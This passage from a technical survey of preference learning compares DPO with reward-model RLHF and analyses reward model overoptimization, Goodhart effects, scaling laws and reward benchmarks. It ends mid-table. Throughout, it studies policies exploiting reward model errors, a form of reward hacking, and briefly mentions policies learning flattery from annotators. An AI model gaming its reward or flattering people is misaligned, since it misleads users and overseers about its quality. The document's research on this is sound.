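It is strange that the two-stage method outperforms direct training on preferences, because the reward model learns only from the comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

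They then tested for the gap in practice, again with Reddit summaries. To rule out differences between optimizers, they used DPO for both routes. They trained the one-stage policy on the human comparisons. For the two-stage policy, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data. A round of the two-stage method also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

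Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Extra training steps couldn't account for it, because both policies took the same number. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, which suggests that the sampled pairs didn't simply make the optimization easier. The second round still helped when all the comparisons came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need more varied data than the policy.

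They found the least evidence against the idea that judging is easier to learn than generating. In their maze example, a few successful routes are enough to teach a judge that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies.

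This explanation predicts a tie when generating is no harder than judging, and the researchers tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, the second stage added about one point. When they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a ROUGE overlap score, it added nothing. Judging with ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can produce a top-scoring summary by copying it.

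These are good tests because the prediction could have failed. But nearly all the evidence comes from one summarization task, and the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation, which follows from work on how implicit rewards generalize.

### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward ranks responses. It usually ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than a standard reward model trained on the same comparisons. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation that this happens because generating good responses is harder than recognizing them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Finding such a trip is much harder than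 checking one. The implicit reward identified the correct trip in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the standard reward model, even though the model trained with DPO could not generate any correct trips.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on individual words. A standard reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum of log probabilities for particular tokens. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so training that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing.

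The test used prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the standard reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, because training had moved the rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

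The difference was smaller on real datasets, which have much more variety than four wordings for each answer. The next table gives ranking accuracy for models trained on UltraFeedback, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test comparisons | Standard reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
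| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is evidence against any claim that standard reward models always generalize better. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that result. When they trained on math instead, neither kind of reward model did much better than chance on chat and code.

They accept that the difficulty of generating may still affect the quality of the trained policies, which Swamy and colleagues measured. But sensitivity to wording could affect that quality too. This would also fit the tie on ROUGE-L, since attention to particular words should do no harm when the reward counts matching words.

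### When one stage should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out whether DPO or the two-stage method should perform better with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, they perform equally well. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, because it first finds the true reward and then the best policy it can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't use the reward model's faulty scores. InstructGPT, which used a small reward model to train a very large policy, could be an example of this last case.

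*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of DPO failing with a limited policy. The policy chooses among three responses but has only one adjustable parameter. The result depended on which pairs annotators compared most often. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were of the same pair, DPO put the responses in the wrong order and the average reward fell below its starting value.

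Shi and colleagues found that when data is limited, DPO can need many more comparisons than training a separate reward model does. In their task, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained to favor rules that use few features can reach an error of about k ln(d)/n. For 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these formulas give 0.1 for DPO and 0.0035 for the reward model, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial, but it shows that a simple rule can be easier to learn as a reward than as a policy.

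DPO requires less computation and tuning. For a small team, a gain of 0.7 points may not justify training two more networks, generating text throughout training and tuning an unstable algorithm. The team could put that effort into better data instead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a mixture of public comparisons, selected partly by reward scores, that gave better DPO results than larger individual datasets.

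Developers can also combine DPO with a reward model. Swamy and colleagues used DPO on fresh responses that a reward model had ranked, while Meta used fresh human labels for Llama 3. DPO can therefore learn from on-policy data if the data is labeled, and a reward model is the cheapest way to label a lot of it.

Two recent recipes described earlier, Amazon's Rufus-Air and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, combine a reward model with verifiable rewards. Rufus-Air has no DPO stage, and Chang and colleagues put its reward model last because they wanted the reward easiest to game to be used for the shortest time. DPO remains common in low-budget research, including Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and synthetic labels. Most developers publish too little about their training for anyone to count how many still use DPO.

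### Overoptimization without a reward model

Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third method of this kind, SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

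As the policy moved further from its starting point, the win rate first rose and then fell. The curve closely followed a formula that other researchers had found for policies trained against reward models:

win rate = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a weak constraint, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but performance still fell.

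The cause must differ from the usual one, because no separate reward model is scoring unfamiliar responses. Rafailov and colleagues suggest the cause is that very different policies can minimize the loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely at the start. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 1% and the third 98% has the same loss as the starting policy. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses would be 0.99 nats for this policy, but DPO never samples responses from the policy.

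The researchers saw the same thing in a small simulation with a single comparison. All three methods made both sequences in the comparison less likely and moved probability to sequences outside the data. With the language models, the preferred responses also became less likely during training, but the win rate rose at first, so some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses seems to be a normal part of learning.

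Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy gave a useful warning. Among models of the same size, a policy that ranked held-out comparisons more accurately did not reliably write better summaries. A team using DPO therefore has to judge the policy's own responses during training to know when to stop.

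## What happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model

Both DPO policies and policies trained against a separate reward model get worse if they move too far from their starting point. This overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. How far a team can optimize a policy before its responses get worse depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

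### Selecting on noise

Random noise is the mildest kind of error. Suppose a response's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error that has nothing to do with its quality, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0. A response with a high proxy reward is then probably both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that a response with proxy reward u has an expected true reward of

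u × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise each have a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-n with n = 16 selects the highest of 16 draws, which for a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

proxy reward of the chosen response = 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50

true reward of the chosen response = 2.50 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.25

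The other 1.25 comes from noise. If the noise had a variance of 3, the proxy reward would be 3.53 and the true reward only 0.88, so the worse reward model would give the higher score.

With 1,000 responses instead of 16, the proxy reward rises to 4.58 and the true reward to 2.29. The true reward gains half as much as the proxy for any n. Noise of this kind makes a reward model overestimate the gains from optimization, but it never causes further optimization to lower the true reward.

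The same holds for a trained policy. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(u/β). If the proxy reward is normal with standard deviation s, this raises its average by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), which gives

gain in proxy reward = s√(2 KL)

Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence, which is one reason to plot rewards against √KL.

### Rare but enormous errors

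The true reward can fall if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors decreases more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the reward model scores responses perfectly, except that one in 1,000 contains something that earns it a huge bonus, whatever its quality. The bonuses vary so widely that the response with the largest one always gets the highest score.

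| Responses drawn | Chance that none has a bonus | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 16 | 98.4% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

The bonuses are unrelated to quality, so a response chosen for its bonus is of average quality. The true reward therefore ends up where it started, and no lower.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors and show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. Responses scoring above 1,000 then make up one in a billion of the starting policy's responses. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of responses above one million to one in 100,000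 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. That policy is almost identical to the starting policy, so its responses are no better. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise its average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

Current reward models probably don't have such tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling's 7-billion-parameter reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2 points above an ordinary response. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, but would be more than 13 nats from the chat model because the sequence is so improbable.

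They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. Real policies get worse instead, so they conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. They concede that a better search might still find heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones they tested.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

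Response length illustrates how a reward model's errors can depend on quality. Suppose a response L hundred words longer than usual has a true reward of L − L²/8, because extra detail helps at first and then becomes tedious. This curve is almost straight within 100 words of the usual length, so if annotators only compare responses in that range, the reward model learns to add one point per hundred words.

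| L | Proxy reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | −6 | 18 |

The error is tiny on the responses annotators compared, so held-out comparisons of the same kind would hardly reveal it. The error grows with the square of the distance from those responses, and the true reward falls without limit. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example, and mention that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

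Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling ones (those within 1 of the average). Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.74. Keeping only those above 3.5 gives about 0.31, because middling responses with lucky scores are then over 100 times as common as truly outstanding ones. (Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at 0. It should be 1, since the better middling responses need less luck to reach a high score.)

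*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful, and traces the difference to the tails of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality, and gives a case in which the true reward shrinks toward zero because the largest errors fall on the worst responses. The relationship between errors and quality can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

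### Measuring the curve

Measuring the curve precisely with human judgments would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

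They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With d = √KL, the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how steeply the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise lowers α, while β comes mostly from errors on responses unlike those in the training data.

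For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this formula is strictly an upper bound.

The researchers found both formulas by trying out different ones, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well when they drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

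### Where the true reward peaks

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

d\* = α / (2β)

R\* = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1:

d\* = e^(α/β − 1)

R\* = βd\*

With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses per prompt, and the true reward there is 1.0. For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented:

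| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The peak is broad, so a team that stops between 25 and 100 nats loses at most about 6% of the possible gain. But the peak's position is very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the peak from 54.6 nats to 7.4 and lowers its height from 1.48 to 0.82. A team that kept its old stopping point after switching to a slightly worse reward model could lose most of the benefit.

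Best-of-n sampling seldom goes far past the peak in true reward, because n, the number of responses sampled per prompt, grows exponentially with the KL divergence. In the invented example, the true reward returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a policy can also change in ways that don't affect reward, such as using one synonym more often than another, and every such change adds to the divergence. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between the two scores at first, but reached a higher peak gold score.

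### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and β changed smoothly enough for the researchers to predict the peak for each size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size. A larger reward model therefore let the policy go further before it got worse, while the initial rise stayed about the same.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training longer on the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need much less data to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results.

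"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

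Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is more surprising, since the penalty is supposed to protect against this problem. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also led to a higher proxy reward at the same distance, so the reward model overstated the policy's quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

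### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows as

√min(ln M, K)

In the proof, the true rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Two limits then apply to any policy.

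The KL budget sets one limit. The starting policy picks responses without regard to their reward, and moving K nats away from it can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), the same formula as in the noise example.

The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. A policy can do no better than to pick the best of the responses that annotators compared, and the highest of N normal draws is, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

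gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

To show that a policy can come close to this, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing each with every other, which reveals their complete ranking. Taking the square root of the number of responses only halves its logarithm, so the gain still grows in the same way. When labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well, given enough comparisons.

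The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats. But the proof gives only an upper bound. It doesn't explain why true reward falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing that proxy further never lowers the expected true reward.

In the test, the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron was the gold model and labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They also reweighted the sampled responses by e^(βu), where β now sets how strongly the proxy reward u counts.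 This approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

For five of the settings, the next table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold scores that each fitted curve explains. In the noisy settings, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | Fit with √ln M | Fit with ln M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
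| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The results clearly rule out faster growth. In the first setting, a curve in √M reached only 0.803 and a straight line in M only 0.571. The results are much weaker evidence for √ln M over ln M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. At 13,400 comparisons, ln M has covered half of its total rise and √ln M has covered 54%.

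Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but

√ln 600 = 2.53

√ln 300,000 = 3.55

which is a rise of only 40%. Another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons. The gold score itself need not rise by 40%, because the fitted line is a + b√ln M, and the intercept a changes the proportions. If a were −1.5 and b were 1, for example, the gain would double from 1.03 to 2.05.

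The theory also matches the experiment only loosely. In the theory, a policy gains nothing from responses that nobody compared, but in the experiment every response to the 128 test prompts was new. All of the gain therefore came from the reward model's ability to generalize. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability, so the good fit supports the shape of the formula more than the reasoning behind it. The smallest dataset came from two prompts and the largest from 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

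### Real annotators and trained policies

Both experiments treat a gold reward model's scores as the truth, but those scores are sometimes wrong. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy model picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 responses, the proxy picked a tornado, scored at −0.34, which looks like overoptimization. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

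A gold model also can't reveal errors that annotators share. If annotators favor flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will reward flattery, so a flattering policy will score well on what the experiment treats as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that proxy and gold models may make similar mistakes, which would hide some of the damage from optimization.

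Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator of human feedback for cheap experiments. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, but its labels varied too little and gave a misleading picture of overoptimization. The simulator therefore used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels at random. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, with that much noise, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16.

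Stiennon and colleagues optimized several summarization policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, annotators liked the summaries less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. The most heavily optimized policies had a KL divergence of around 250 nats from the starting policy. Quality as judged by real annotators therefore also rises and then falls, although this experiment is too small to confirm either of Gao and colleagues' formulas.

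Aouad and colleagues' tests are also limited because they didn't involve training any policies. Best-of-n and reweighting can only choose among responses that the starting policy has already written, and best-of-n reaches about 8 nats with 8,192 responses. Reinforcement learning can make a policy write responses that would almost never appear in such a sample, and a reward model's errors are likely to be largest on those responses. Aouad and colleagues list tests with trained policies and human preferences as future work.

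Other 2026 experiments did train policies, and the gold score again rose and then fell. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy learned from rubric scores on medical questions. Its gold score on a separate set of hard health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

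In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. A language model judged pairs of fresh responses, and the policy learned from its choices through DPO. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. With judges that reasoned in writing before choosing, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size may arise because they measured the peak in KL divergence rather than training steps, and the larger policy may have moved further with each step. A larger judge generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

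Weakening the KL constraint also raised the gold score here. The weakest of the five settings reached the highest score, probably because these runs ended before the policies had moved far enough for the constraint to help.

These results depend heavily on the gold evaluator. It rated policies trained with judges that answered immediately higher than those trained with judges that reasoned first. For 4-billion-parameter policies, the lead was 135 Elo points with 4-billion-parameter judges and 269 with 14-billion-parameter ones, which on the usual scale would mean winning about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 40 pairs of stories in each setting, the higher-rated policies won only 17 and 25. With the 4-billion-parameter judges, 94% of the higher-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

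## Which reward errors matter, and whether tests catch them

The surest way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people read the policy's responses. That takes a training run for every candidate, so teams test reward models beforehand, nearly always by ranking accuracy, which is the share of comparisons held out of training in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Annotators disagree with each other, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. The held-out comparisons usually share their prompts, annotators and response-writing models with the training data, so high accuracy is only weak evidence of how the model handles different data.

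### Public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark behind many of the scores in earlier sections, comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Its leaderboard reports ranking accuracy in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Three of the top five models at launch were DPO policies, which the benchmark scored by their implicit rewards.

Leading scores on RewardBench soon passed 95%, and the benchmark became less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. That paper introduced a competing benchmark, but RewardBench's own makers later saw signs that outside developers had been tuning their models to the test.

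*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. This format alone lowers scores. If a model gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it would beat all three wrong responses only 73% of the time (0.9³). The table shows two of the paper's highest-scoring models: a small reward model trained on comparisons, and a general-purpose Google model prompted to judge.

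| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no false statements | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers this question, not a similar one | 98.4 | 80.5 |
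| Ties | 102 | Is any one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among right answers. Scores of 2.1 for red, 1.9 for green and 0.5 for pink pass both tests. Scores of 5, 2 and 1.5 rank the same answers correctly but fail the second test, and they would push a policy toward always saying "red" much harder than away from saying "pink".

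The Skywork model was still hard to beat a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists it at 84.1, ahead of two reasoning reward models with 32 billion parameters (70.1 and 71.0) and a rubric system (82.3). *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also gives it the highest average over three benchmarks, but that paper's own rubric-based judge scored higher on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) and lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7). The average is therefore probably a poor guide for a team that cares mostly about one domain.

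### What the scores predict

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n. The policy, an early version of Tülu 3 trained only by imitation, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks. The researchers chose a weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

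The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same policy was trained by PPO in separate runs with 17 reward models, and its scores were averaged over nine benchmarks. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained by DPO on similar data reached 60.3. The table shows six of the PPO runs. Its last two columns average different benchmarks, so they can't be compared.

| Reward model's starting point | Comparisons it learned from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
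|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy, so a low benchmark score is a useful warning. Above about 50, higher scores did not improve the policy further. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

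Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama-based reward models to their not having been trained from the same model as the policy. Changing the KL penalty did not help. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse. However, the team tested only a narrow range of models. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share a base model and differ only in their later training, and no reward model had a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which excluded most other families. They advise training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished network.

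Work from 2026 also finds that accuracy predicts training results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences and found that their rankings of reward models correlated at most 0.37 with results after PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n, but policies trained with PPO against two of them quickly got worse. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after RLHF. A score that also checks the model's written reasons reached a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset. That is promising, but the score can't be used for standard reward models, because they don't write reasons.

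### Equal accuracy, different policies

Ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair the same. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often, and two reward models, P and Q, score them. Training against each model then finds the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.2.

| Response | True reward | Score from P | Score from Q | Share after training on P | Share after training on Q |
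|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 93% | 5% |
| B: confident but wrong | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5% | 93% |
| C: off topic | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1% | 2% |
| D: empty | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2% | 1% |

P ranks C and D in the wrong order, and Q does the same with A and B. Each gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. Training on P raises the average true reward from 0.325 to 0.94, while training on Q lowers it from 0.325 to 0.23.

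### Scores that are too close together

Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good training. Suppose a third reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. It ranks them correctly, but the same training would raise the true reward only from 0.325 to about 0.34.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's own responses and their mean. The argument is easiest to follow for a policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Write V for the policy's average score. The slope of V with respect to the logit of response y is

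π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, move each logit along this slope. With small steps and no KL penalty, V therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes:

rate = Σ π(y)² (r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)² = reward variance

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. If the responses the policy is likely to write all score about the same, every slope is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. At the start of training in the example, the true reward rises 36 times as fast with P as with the perfectly accurate model, even though P misranks a pair.

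Razin and colleagues prove that a small slope at the start doesn't grow quickly, and that the time needed to gain any fixed amount of reward, proxy or true, is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, as long as the inaccurate one gives a good response a far higher score than anything else. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

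Multiplying the third model's scores by 30 would fix the problem in the example, and developers do rescale scores. Rescaling fails when most of a reward model's score range covers responses the policy never writes, for instance when gibberish scores −5 and every competent response scores about 0.5. Whether the scores are too close together therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

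To test this, the researchers used an open reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on its labels, varying how many of the compared responses came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. All scores were on the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
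|---|---|---|---|
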